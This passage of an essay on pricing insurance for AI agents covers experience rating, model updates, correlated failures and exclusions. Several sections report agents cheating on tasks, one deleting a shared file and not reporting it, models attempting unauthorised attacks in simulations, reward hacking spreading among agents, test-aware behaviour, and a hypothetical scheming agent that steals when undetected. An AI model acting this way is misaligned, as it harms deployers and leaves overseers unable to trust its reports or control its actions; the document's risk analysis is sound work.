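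In the audit, an expert accepted 295 of 300 prepared labels unchanged, but this is limited evidence of their accuracy because approving a label is easier than producing the same one independently. The reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The paper acknowledges that the audit cannot confirm the dollar amounts.

Even with accurate prices and the tail charge used in DataSync, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. These figures leave out the insurer's own capital and reinsurance, both of which a real insurer would have. The paper also shows that better pricing cannot diversify away a failure common to all customers.

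### Whether test scores predict claims

Published test scores for agents vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A real customer might well make a claim for such a loss.

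The test covers 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the provider's name would be a poor rating factor.

An insurer would have to turn this nearly 80-fold spread into a price difference in its rating plan. Suppose that cheating causes 1% of claims when the retailer's agent runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, and that such claims rise in proportion to the score. Switching to Gemini 3.8 Flash would then make total claims about 1.8 times as frequent. If cheating causes 10% of claims instead, total claims would become almost nine times as frequent. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth. Small differences at the top of the ranking are even less informative, since an agent would score 0.8% if it cheated a fifth of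 the time in one scenario and never in the other 24.

Scores also depend on how the test is run. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, whereas earlier audits had found it in 3.4% of successful runs and 0.3% of all logs. Strict instructions reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for cheating with an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. A newer model can also do worse than an older one. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the new model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

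Insurers could solve part of this problem by giving every applicant the same test and repeating it after each model change. They should also test the deployer's whole system, including the deployer's own instructions. If stricter instructions make the retailer's agent safer, the score should reflect that. Scores would then be comparable, but insurers still wouldn't know how many claims to expect at a given score.

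Testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when the teammate's work had been accepted. If the retailer uses several agents that share their work, the insurer should test them as a group.

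The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objects to benchmarks in particular. Global Reinsurance explains that benchmarks score a model's capability on fixed tasks and do not fully capture how it behaves outside controlled conditions. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* adds that developers who chase the same scores may make their models more alike, leaving insurers with fewer differences to price. Trout and colleagues largely agree, finding benchmarks useful for a first screening but too imprecise to price a specific deployment. They rely instead on tests of the deployed system. Those tests require access, however, and Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports Gallagher Re's concern that independent testers cannot examine the most advanced models when developers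 restrict their release.

A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work, and a good score would then overstate its safety. Traces of ordinary work partly avoid this problem.

Insurance Thought Leadership argues that test data from firms such as Armilla and AIUC is not independent, because the company that runs the tests may also profit from selling the insurance. An insurer does have a reason to test honestly, because it pays the claims if it passes a dangerous agent. That incentive is weaker when the tester arranges cover that another company underwrites, as AIUC does with Beazley. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would separate testing from selling insurance. Even with independent testing, policyholders would still fear that an insurer will use their data to dispute a claim, and insurers would still fear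 being liable if they find a weakness and do nothing about it.

The most serious objection to pricing from tests is that no published work yet connects a test score to the frequency of claims. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of such a link. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn from early audits which tests are most predictive, which means that insurers do not know yet. Zhu sensibly treats tests as evidence of how agents can cause losses, not as loss experience.

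Insurers could check whether scores predict claims by sorting policyholders by score and comparing their later claims, the method NCCI uses to check its mods. Suppose retailers with good scores average 0.4 insured claims a year and those with bad scores average 0.6. With about 200 retailers in each group, one year of claims would have roughly a four-in-five chance of revealing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison would use about 200 claims in total, far fewer than the 3,570 that one retailer would need for a fully credible record of its own. Many of the agents would have changed by the end of the year, but evidence that a test separates safer deployers from riskier ones might stay useful for longer than the claims themselves.

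## When the agent changes faster than its record

Experience rating assumes that the risk an insurer covers next year is the same one that produced the past claims. This is close to true for a roofing company. The company replaces its workers a few at a time, and falling off a roof is as dangerous as it was five years ago.

An AI agent's risk can change overnight. The furniture retailer might move its agent to a new version of the model, which could be more or less careful. It might give the agent a new tool, such as the power to change a supplier's bank details, or a new job, such as negotiating prices. Even if the agent stays the same, the risk can rise as fraudsters learn which forged invoices get past it. Trout and colleagues point out that employees fall for fraud too, but that employers don't change how their whole workforce thinks all at once.

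NCCI's formula makes this worse by leaving out the most recent policy year, and some losses take even longer to reach the record. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that experience rating has limited effect on harms that surface years after their cause, because the premium changes so late. By the time a slow lawsuit over an agent ends in a payment, the deployer will probably have retired the version that caused the harm.

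Agents also change between when an insurer sets the price and when the policy comes up for renewal. Charging for usage deals with part of this, because the premium rises with the number of payments. But usage doesn't measure what the agent is allowed to do, and raising its refund ceiling from $200 to $2,000 adds no transactions. Trout and colleagues would therefore also make payouts depend on whether the policyholder has kept to agreed standards. That would discourage the retailer from loosening its controls mid-year, though a retailer that did so by accident could be refused a payout after a loss.

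### Giving old years less weight

Actuaries can handle a risk that changes over time by giving older years less weight. *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters* (Mahler, 1990) illustrates this with baseball, treating each team as a policyholder and the share of games it lost in a season as its claims. The data covered 16 teams over 60 seasons of about 150 games each. No team dropped out and the results were final, which is rarely true of insurance data.

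Some teams were persistently worse than others, so their past results were worth using, but teams also changed. The correlation between results was about 0.64 for seasons one year apart, about 0.29 for those five years apart and about 0.1 for those ten years apart. The last figure is too low to distinguish from chance.

Mahler found that when every season counted equally, using more seasons made the predictions worse. More seasons would have improved them if each team's quality had been constant. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better. Predicting that every team would lose half its games, regardless of its record, gives an error of about 0.0095.

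| Seasons used | Error with equal weights | Error with the best weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0051 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 0.0070 | 0.0047 |

Even with the best weights, nine extra seasons cut the error by only about a tenth. When Mahler used three seasons, the best weights were 56% for the latest season, 18% for the two before it combined, and the remaining quarter for the league average.

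The one-season method's error also rose by about a third in one league and a quarter in the other when the newest available season was two years old instead of one. The best weight for that season fell from about two thirds to a half. Mahler notes that insurers more often have the older data, as they do under NCCI's plan.

Mahler's weights would not suit the retailer. A season of 150 games is informative by itself, but the retailer has only one insured claim every two years. Its insurer would usually have no claims to look at if it kept only the latest year, and adding earlier years would make the record out of date.

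### When each update halves the record

The earlier class of agents averaged 0.2 claims per agent-year, and its class rate carried as much weight as ten agent-years of a deployer's own experience. Now assume that every model update halves the value of all earlier experience. The insurer counts the current version's record in full, the previous version's at one half, the one before that at a quarter, and so on. With one update a year, a single agent's effective exposure at the end of year n is

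1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ agent-years,

which never reaches 2. The table shows the estimated claims per agent-year for an agent that has never had a claim.

| Years without a claim | No updates | One update a year | One update every three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.190 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.190 |

If the agent is updated once a year, a perfect record lowers the estimate by at most a sixth, however long the record is. If the agent is updated every three months, the reduction is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes in the first year.

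The halving is an assumption. More generally, if an agent gathers e agent-years between updates and a share r of the record's value survives each one, effective exposure cannot exceed

e / (1 − r).

If 90% of a record's value survived a yearly update, the ceiling would be ten agent-years, and the deployer's own record could eventually get as much weight as the class rate. An insurer could estimate r, the share that survives, much as Mahler measured drift, by checking how closely deployers' claims before an update correlate with their claims afterwards. The share is probably well above zero, because part of the record reflects the deployer. For example, a retailer that confirms suppliers' bank details by phone will presumably keep doing so after an update.

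Pooling increases e but leaves r unchanged. That is enough for common losses, because 300 retailers produce plenty of claims between updates, but not for the rare $50 million loss. Without updates, ten clean years across 300 deployers could show that the rate of such losses was below 1 in 1,000. If a yearly update halves the weight of the earlier record, their effective exposure never passes 600 agent-years, so the upper bound never falls below 0.5% a year, or $250,000 per agent. With an update every three months, the bound stays at 2%, or $1 million per agent, however long the clean record lasts.

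### The ransomware surge

Mahler's teams could change only relative to one another, because one team's loss is another's win and the league average is always 50%. In insurance the average can also move, and then the class rate is wrong for everyone. This happened to cyber insurers when ransomware spread. Criminals encrypted victims' files and demanded money for the key, and many gangs also began threatening to publish stolen data.

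The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, found that the average loss ratio of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020. The average price of a policy rose by only 0.38% in 2020, so the cost of claims per policy went up by roughly half. Marketplace's *As ransomware and other cyberattacks grow, cyber insurance struggles to keep up* (2021) gives a similar estimate from the rating agency Fitch, of 47 cents in claims per premium dollar in 2019 and 73 cents in 2020. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected a larger rise in the Lloyd's market, from a loss ratio of 37% on policies written in 2015 to 129% on those written in 2019.

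Insurers then raised prices steeply. Carrier Management (2022) reported that American cyber prices rose 96% year on year in the third quarter of 2021, and Marsh put the fourth-quarter rise at 130% in the United States and 92% in Britain. Coverage limits in some industries also fell from $10 million to $5 million. Even so, the American loss ratio for 2021 fell only one point, to 66%, according to figures from the broker Aon in Insurance Insider US's *Cyber industry decreased loss ratio and increased premiums in 2021*. It fell further in 2022, which *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* attributes to less frequent losses as well as higher premiums. Part of the delay arose because an insurer can usually raise a policy's price only at renewal.

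The cause is disputed. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a spike in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not anticipated, and say past trends were unreliable because attackers kept changing their tactics. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly secured systems, and notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. The annual figures do not show which explanation is right, because the largest jump came in 2020, when policies written in 2019 were still running. On either account, an insurer would not have foreseen the spike from earlier claims. A company with a clean record up to 2019 would have earned a discount under experience rating just as its risk was rising.

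Trout concludes more hopefully from this and other cases that insurers have priced risks fairly well when they knew about them but were unsure of their size, and have done badly with risks they had not considered. Everyone in the market knows that agents change, so insurers can at least add a charge for it, though they still have to guess which change will be expensive.

### Longer tasks and familiar mistakes

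Trout and colleagues argue that claims data will go out of date quickly. As evidence, they report that, as of July 2026, the length of task that coding agents could complete without human help was doubling about every four months, with similar rates for other kinds of work. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold over a three-year experience period.

However, task length measures what an agent can do, not how often it causes a claim. The retailer's agent issues the same short refund whether its model could work alone for an hour or a week. The doubling matters most for deployers that use the new ability to give their agents longer jobs, because more can go wrong before anyone checks the work.

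The rate of many small failures may also stay fairly stable from one version to the next, because it depends partly on people. Fraudsters determine how many forged invoices reach the retailer, and its staff determine how often they enter a wrong refund rule. Trout and colleagues give this some indirect support, citing research in which agents' reliability (their consistency, robustness and predictability) improved more slowly than their capabilities. But Trout and colleagues' index of incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. If the retailer's incident rate fell similarly, its old claims would overstate how often its current agent fails.

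Old claims could still understate the cost of a bad failure. Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy in 2022, which cost the airline only a few hundred dollars. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

An insurer should therefore discount some parts of the record faster than others. It could use several years of data on how often agents in a fixed role make small mistakes, but it should quickly stop relying on old data about how large a loss can get. For the retailer, the data on forged invoices would stay useful longer, but those invoices account for only about a fifth of the insurer's expected payout. Employees may enter wrong refund rules as often as before, but a faster agent with a higher refund ceiling would lose more money over the same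 weekend.

### Careless agents and strategic agents

Even if an agent never changes, its clean record is evidence of safety only if an unsafe agent would probably have failed on the same occasions. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

odds that the agent is unsafe, after a clean record = odds before × (chance of a clean record if unsafe / chance of a clean record if safe).

Suppose a careless agent pays 1% of the forged invoices it receives and a safe one never pays any. If 40 forged invoices arrive each year, the careless agent has a 30% chance of getting through three years without paying one. An insurer that initially thought one agent in ten was careless should, after three years without a paid forgery, put the chance that this agent is careless at about 3%. This evidence comes entirely from the 120 forgeries, so if none had arrived, 1.5 million correct payments would not have distinguished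 the two agents.

A strategic agent behaves well until it would gain from causing harm. Trout and colleagues list scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, as an alignment failure, separate from reliability failures such as inconsistent performance. For example, an agent might be willing to steal only if it could take $1 million undetected, while its deployer limits each payment to $5,000. This agent is as certain as a safe one to have a clean record, so the ratio in the formula is 1, and the insurer should be exactly as worried after thirty clean years as on the first day. The credibility formula would still lower the agent's premium every year, because it assumes that claims arrive at random and at a steady rate.

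Real cases might be less extreme. A strategic agent that sometimes misjudged its chances would leave evidence, and an insurer might learn more from one blocked attempt than from years without a claim. But nobody knows how common such agents are or how often they would make such mistakes. If the deployer later raises the payment limit to $1 million, the agent will face a situation that appears nowhere in its record.

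A tester can stage what looks to the agent like a safe chance to steal, provided the agent does not recognise the test. A $5,000 limit enforced by the bank works on careless and strategic agents alike, so an insurer could reasonably give a discount for it without knowing which kind it is covering.

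## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

Suppose the provider of the underlying model releases a faulty update on a Friday, and the 300 retailers with the same refund agent all have their bad weekend at once. Each loses $600,000, and their insurer owes each of them the $500,000 limit. The insurer must pay $150 million in total, more than four times the $36 million it collects from the group in a year.

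Accumulation risk, the chance that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once, undermines the pooling that insurance depends on.

### Where common losses come from

A single point of failure is a component that many policyholders depend on, such as a model or a cloud service. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. A supplier can spread a flaw even when it means to improve its product. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, but withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A similar change could make refund agents at hundreds of shops too agreeable.

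The 80% figure overstates how far one flaw would spread, because it covers three companies that each sell several models, and those models fail in different ways. Most application developers also keep another provider's model ready as a backup. That protects a retailer against an outage, but the software will probably not switch to the backup if the main model is giving plausible wrong answers.

A shared trigger is an outside event that causes losses at firms with no supplier in common. For example, an appeal court could widen companies' liability for what their agents do, or an attacker could find hidden instructions that work on every major model. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, but Trout and colleagues know of no such attack that has caused a major loss. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months,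 so an old weakness has less time to cause damage.

Losses can also arise when agents react to one another. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which AI agents traded a single asset alongside random traders. With ordinary market commentary, the agents kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. The researchers then gave every agent commentary that falsely described the asset's stated value as 25–30% too high. When agents did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times its baseline. The false commentary was a shared trigger, but the agents' own trades also moved the price they all saw next. According to Trout and colleagues, odd behaviour among groups of agents outside the laboratory has so far been short-lived and has caused no catastrophic loss.

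### Why more policies do not help

Actuaries can calculate how much a common cause weakens pooling. Suppose that each year is a shock year with probability q and an ordinary year otherwise. A policy's loss has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² in an ordinary year, and mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² in a shock year. Within either kind of year, the losses of the N policyholders are independent.

The variance of the average loss per policy then has two parts. One is luck within a year, which shrinks as the insurer adds policies. The other is the difference between the two kinds of year. The expected loss jumps between μ₀ and μ₁, and the variance of a quantity that takes only two values is q(1 − q) times the squared distance between them. Adding the two parts gives

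Var(average loss) = [(1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²] / N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

As N grows, the first term goes to zero. The second term doesn't contain N, so the variance approaches q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)², and selling more policies can't reduce it below that. Xu and colleagues give the same limiting variance for agents that share a model, and conclude that an insurer also needs limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop.

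Now take a book of 1,000 policies, each of which pays $1 million at most once a year. Every policy has a 0.5% yearly chance of a claim of its own, and there is a 0.5% yearly chance that a flaw in the shared model makes all 1,000 claim together. An ordinary year costs $5 million on average and a shock year costs $1 billion, so the expected cost is

0.995 × $5 million + 0.005 × $1,000 million ≈ $10 million a year.

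The table compares this book with one in which claims are independent but each policy has the same overall chance of a claim, about 1%. It shows the standard deviation of the average loss per policy. The expected loss per policy is about $10,000 in both books.

| Policies | All claims independent | With the common event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $99,400 | $99,400 |
| 10 | $31,400 | $73,600 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $70,500 |
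| 1,000 | $3,100 | $70,200 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $70,200 |

With the common event, a thousand policies give an average about as steady as two independent policies would.

The insurer would probably not see this in its own records. The chance that 20 years pass without a common event is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. The insurer would then have seen around 100 claims in 20,000 policy-years, costing about $5 million a year, with a standard error of only about $500,000. By the usual tests this is a good estimate, but it is half the true cost. There is a 9% chance that the common event happens once in the 20 years, and the average would then be about $55 million a year, more than five times the true cost.

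The 20,000 policy-years provide plenty of evidence about policyholders' separate claims, but only 20 observations of whether the shared model fails. By the rule of three, 20 years without a shared failure rule out only a yearly chance of failure above about 15%, and a failure with that probability would cost the insurer $150 million a year on average. Selling another 9,000 policies would not improve the estimate, because the insurer would still have observed the same model for the same 20 years. No real model stays in use for nearly that long.

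### Whether different models fail together

An insurer could try to avoid this by spreading its policies over several providers. Suppose the 1,000 policies are split equally among three models, each with a separate 0.5% chance of failing. A model failure would then cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion. Such a failure would be three times as likely, so the expected cost would stay the same, but the standard deviation of the book's yearly cost would fall from $70 million to about $41 million. This entire reduction depends on the models failing independently.

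There is a lot of evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second, so changing provider would remove little of the overlap. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

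The pattern also appears in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In the trading study, Ross and colleagues measured how far seven models departed from what the asset's value alone would justify. They calculated that averaging these departures over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports growing evidence that models also share weaknesses to attack.

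*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what agents do at work. Coding agents using 23 models wrote versions of a program that decides whether to authorise a missile launch, in three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million test inputs through the 48 programs that passed a first check. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

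Ron and colleagues also found that taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, because voting removed mistakes that only one program made. It did little to remove shared mistakes, so the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, nearly as many as the 429 on which programs had failed together.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement is surprising. Two unrelated models both tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. They also give a reason to distrust that result. If all the models in a sample are alike, a shared weakness looks the same as a hard question.

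This dispute matters less to an insurer than to a computer scientist, because if every refund agent pays a certain forged invoice, the claims arrive together whether the models share a flaw or the forgery is simply very good. The insurer can still take from the debate that failures differ somewhat from model to model, so spreading policies over providers has some value. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) supports this with a study of 38 models. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was still above zero among the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common, but it was only about half as high as among the most similar pairs.

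None of these studies measures accumulation risk. Two agents with the same weakness produce claims together only if something exploits it at both firms around the same time. A forged invoice that fools every model is a much larger problem if it goes to 300 shops overnight than if one fraudster sends it to one shop. Nobody has data on how often a shared weakness is exploited at many firms at once, so insurers have to use judgement to choose a value for q.

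### Scenarios and capital

Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes handle this problem by simulating disasters instead of waiting for them. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to do the same for AI. A scenario would define the event, trace how it spreads from firm to firm, and estimate the loss an insurer should expect to exceed once in 100 or once in 250 years.

The choice between those two periods can make a large difference. For the book of 1,000 policies, the 1-in-100-year loss is about $12 million and the 1-in-250-year loss is $1 billion. The first figure excludes the common event, which has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. If that chance were 0.3%, the 1-in-250-year figure would exclude the event too.

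For the refund agent, a modeller would start from the $150 million weekend loss and estimate how many of the 300 retailers would actually lose money. Some might delay the update or have a bank limit that stops the refunds. To estimate this, the insurer has to know which model version each policyholder runs and which tools and cloud services it uses. Zhu also recommends mapping these dependencies. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks even the share of agents that rely on the same three providers.

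The insurer can use the scenario to work out how much capital it needs, and policyholders pay for that capital through a loading on their premiums. To pay every claim in a shock year, the insurer needs access to about $1 billion. If this capital costs 5% a year, the charge is $50 million, five times the expected claims. In the book with independent claims, $20 million would be enough in all but about one year in 250, and would cost $1 million a year at the same rate.

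An insurer has to calculate this loading from the whole book. Each policy in the two books has the same 1% chance of the same $1 million claim, so the tail charge that Xu and colleagues add for a single task would be identical in both. The loading would enter the pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose as the accumulation loading. The factor of 1.15 in the earlier premium for the furniture retailer would have to be about 6 in this book. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk from AI low at present, or manageable through exclusions, because most deployments are narrow and the market is young, but they expect it to grow quickly.

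*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that pooling does not diversify the risk when a fleet of agents shares one base model. The paper also objects to relying on capital when harm is irreversible, because reserves cannot retrieve leaked data. For such losses, it recommends controls that make the worst action impossible. Insurance can still compensate the people affected, but an insurer facing a thousand identical leaks would gain more from preventing them than from holding reserves to pay for them.

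Reinsurance spreads the cost further, though less well than it does for natural disasters. A reinsurer can balance Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes, but a faulty model update could reach customers in both places on the same day.

### Sub-limits and aggregation clauses

A sub-limit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within a policy. If each of the 1,000 policies paid at most $100,000 for a failure of the shared model, a failure that hit all of them would cost the insurer $100 million instead of $1 billion, and the insurer's expected yearly cost would fall from $10 million to about $5.5 million. The policyholders would bear the other $900 million. Zhu similarly proposes a separate yearly cap on all of a policyholder's AI losses, along with rules for dividing a loss that has several causes.

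Policies also need aggregation clauses, which state when several losses count as one. For a single retailer, the clause can determine whether the insurer pays $500,000 for the weekend of wrong refunds or nothing. The same question arises in reinsurance. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay whatever exceeds $20 million for any one event. It owes $130 million of the $150 million if the faulty update counts as one event, but nothing if each retailer's weekend is a separate event, in which case the insurer may fail.

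Courts have often decided whether losses count as one event or several by asking whether they happened close together in time and place. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attack on the Twin Towers was one event or two. These tests work badly for software, because one update may cause losses in forty countries over two months as firms install it at different times. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying cause in the contract, for example by stating whether similar false outputs that stem from one bad dataset are a single loss. Such a clause is worded more clearly, but someone still has to trace the outputs to the dataset, and perhaps only the model's provider can do that.

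### Excluding failures of the underlying model

The simplest way for an insurer to avoid a shared loss is to refuse to cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. It concludes that dependence on a few model providers is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, also an author of the Trout report, who thinks insurers can absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

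Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages, defects and false outputs. The exclusion would leave even a careful retailer uninsured against the part of the risk it can do least about, since no single deployer can control such failures.

False outputs are much harder to establish than an outage, which the provider's other customers will have noticed. After the bad weekend, the retailer would blame its own wrongly entered refund rule, which the policy covers, and the insurer would blame the model, which the policy excludes. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would need timestamped logs of the model version in use, the instructions and documents the agent received, each output and action, and any change of settings. Without these logs, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge,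 the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the contract to the claim. An insurer that wants to use the exclusion should make the logs a condition of cover.

With good logs, the insurer could also compare retailers. If 200 agents with different settings began making the same mistake within an hour of an update, the model is the likely cause. If only one agent went wrong, on the day an employee edited its refund rule, it was probably set up badly.

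Broader exclusions avoid this work but leave policyholders with less cover. In *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece in Insurance Journal, Phillips (2026) counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use. Phillips objects, as brokers have, that broad wording lets insurers contest claims caused mainly by human error. Such wording removes the accumulation risk, but it also excludes separate losses, such as those from forged invoices, that insurers can easily pool.

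### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best recent test of how insurers cope with a single point of failure, though it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a corrupted software update. It affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to *CrowdStrike outage insured losses to range from $540m to $1.08bn, says Parametrix* (Willard, 2024). Flights stopped and businesses closed, in some cases for days.

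The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike disruption directly cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion of that, financial companies $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. The risk modeller CyberCube estimated that cyber insurers worldwide would lose $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3–10% of their yearly premiums. These were early estimates by firms that sell risk models or insurance, but they agree on the scale of insured losses.

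Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reported that the rating agency Fitch expected the outage to have no major financial effect on the insurance industry. One reason the effect was small is that policyholders bore most of the damage. Gorelick (2024) reported estimates that the vast majority of it was uninsured. Deductibles, low limits and waiting periods before cover for lost business begins all reduce what an insurer pays in an event like this. The outage is therefore good evidence that such terms protect insurers. It also suggests that a deployer's policy may leave much of its loss from a similar event uncovered.

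CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single insured loss in about 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance. An insurer that had set its capital by the worst event in its own claims would have prepared for a smaller loss. Leading insurers instead held capital against simulated events far more destructive than the outage.

A faulty model update could be harder to contain than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which customers noticed within hours because their computers crashed. If a model update made shops' AI agents refund slightly too much, the agents would keep working, and the losses could grow for weeks before anyone connected them.

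## Whether claims-based premiums make policyholders safer

Limits, exclusions and capital protect an insurer when many policyholders fail at once, but they don't make failures less likely. Supporters of experience rating expect it to reduce failures, at least for ordinary losses, because a firm whose premium will rise after a claim has a reason to prevent one. Workers' compensation is the best place to check whether firms respond this way, because several governments introduced or strengthened experience rating there on known dates, so researchers can compare claims before and after.

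### What happened when employers began to pay for their claims

Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, graded the research on this question. Six studies gave moderate evidence that workplace injuries became less frequent when experience rating was introduced. Seven studies gave moderate evidence that injuries were fewer and less severe where premiums responded more strongly to claims. "Moderate" describes the number, quality and consistency of the studies, not how much safer workplaces became.

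The earlier version of this review, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), also covered government enforcement. It reported strong evidence that injuries fall when inspectors actually cite or fine employers, which was better support than it found for premiums. A broader review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no clear evidence for economic incentives, but it missed some of the studies in the other reviews.

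Most of this research counts claims, which is a weakness because claims fall whether an employer fits a guard to a saw or persuades an injured worker not to file.

In 1986 British Columbia's workers' compensation board began to raise or lower most employers' premiums by up to a third, depending on their claims over the previous two years. In *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006) followed 4,293 firms from 1983 to 1992, none of which had been experience-rated before. The table gives the estimates they trust most, which group firms by industry.

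| Type of claim | Yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Average cost | Change under experience rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical care only | 60.5 | $83 | −8.3% |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | $1,807 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | $30,071 | +33.3% |
| Death | 0.05 | not given | no clear change |

Total claims fell by 8.1%. In a second, firm-by-firm analysis, they fell by 21.4%, and long-term disability claims rose by 24%. All the firms joined the plan within two years of each other, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and other changes in those years could have contributed to these results.

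At the average costs in the table, the extra long-term disability claims add about $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, while the drop in minor claims saves about $10,000. So the total cost of claims probably didn't fall, even though employers had fewer of them.

The plan's rules may explain part of this. The board counted only costs it paid within 30 months, and it awarded more than half of long-term disability benefits after that. An employer could therefore lower its premium by cutting minor claims but had much less to gain from preventing permanent injuries. Campolieti and colleagues suspect that some employers hid minor injuries and disputed serious claims. Hiding injuries would explain the fall in minor claims, but disputes don't clearly explain the rise in long-term claims.

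*Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences* (Lengagne and Afrite, 2015) makes a better comparison, between the French region of North-Picardy and four regions that had always followed the standard rule for charging employers. Under that rule, the last firm to expose the worker to the hazard pays. Before 2007, North-Picardy's insurance office rarely charged employers for musculoskeletal disorders such as back and shoulder injuries. In 2004 it charged them for only 441 of 1,536 recognised cases. The national office then made it follow the standard rule.

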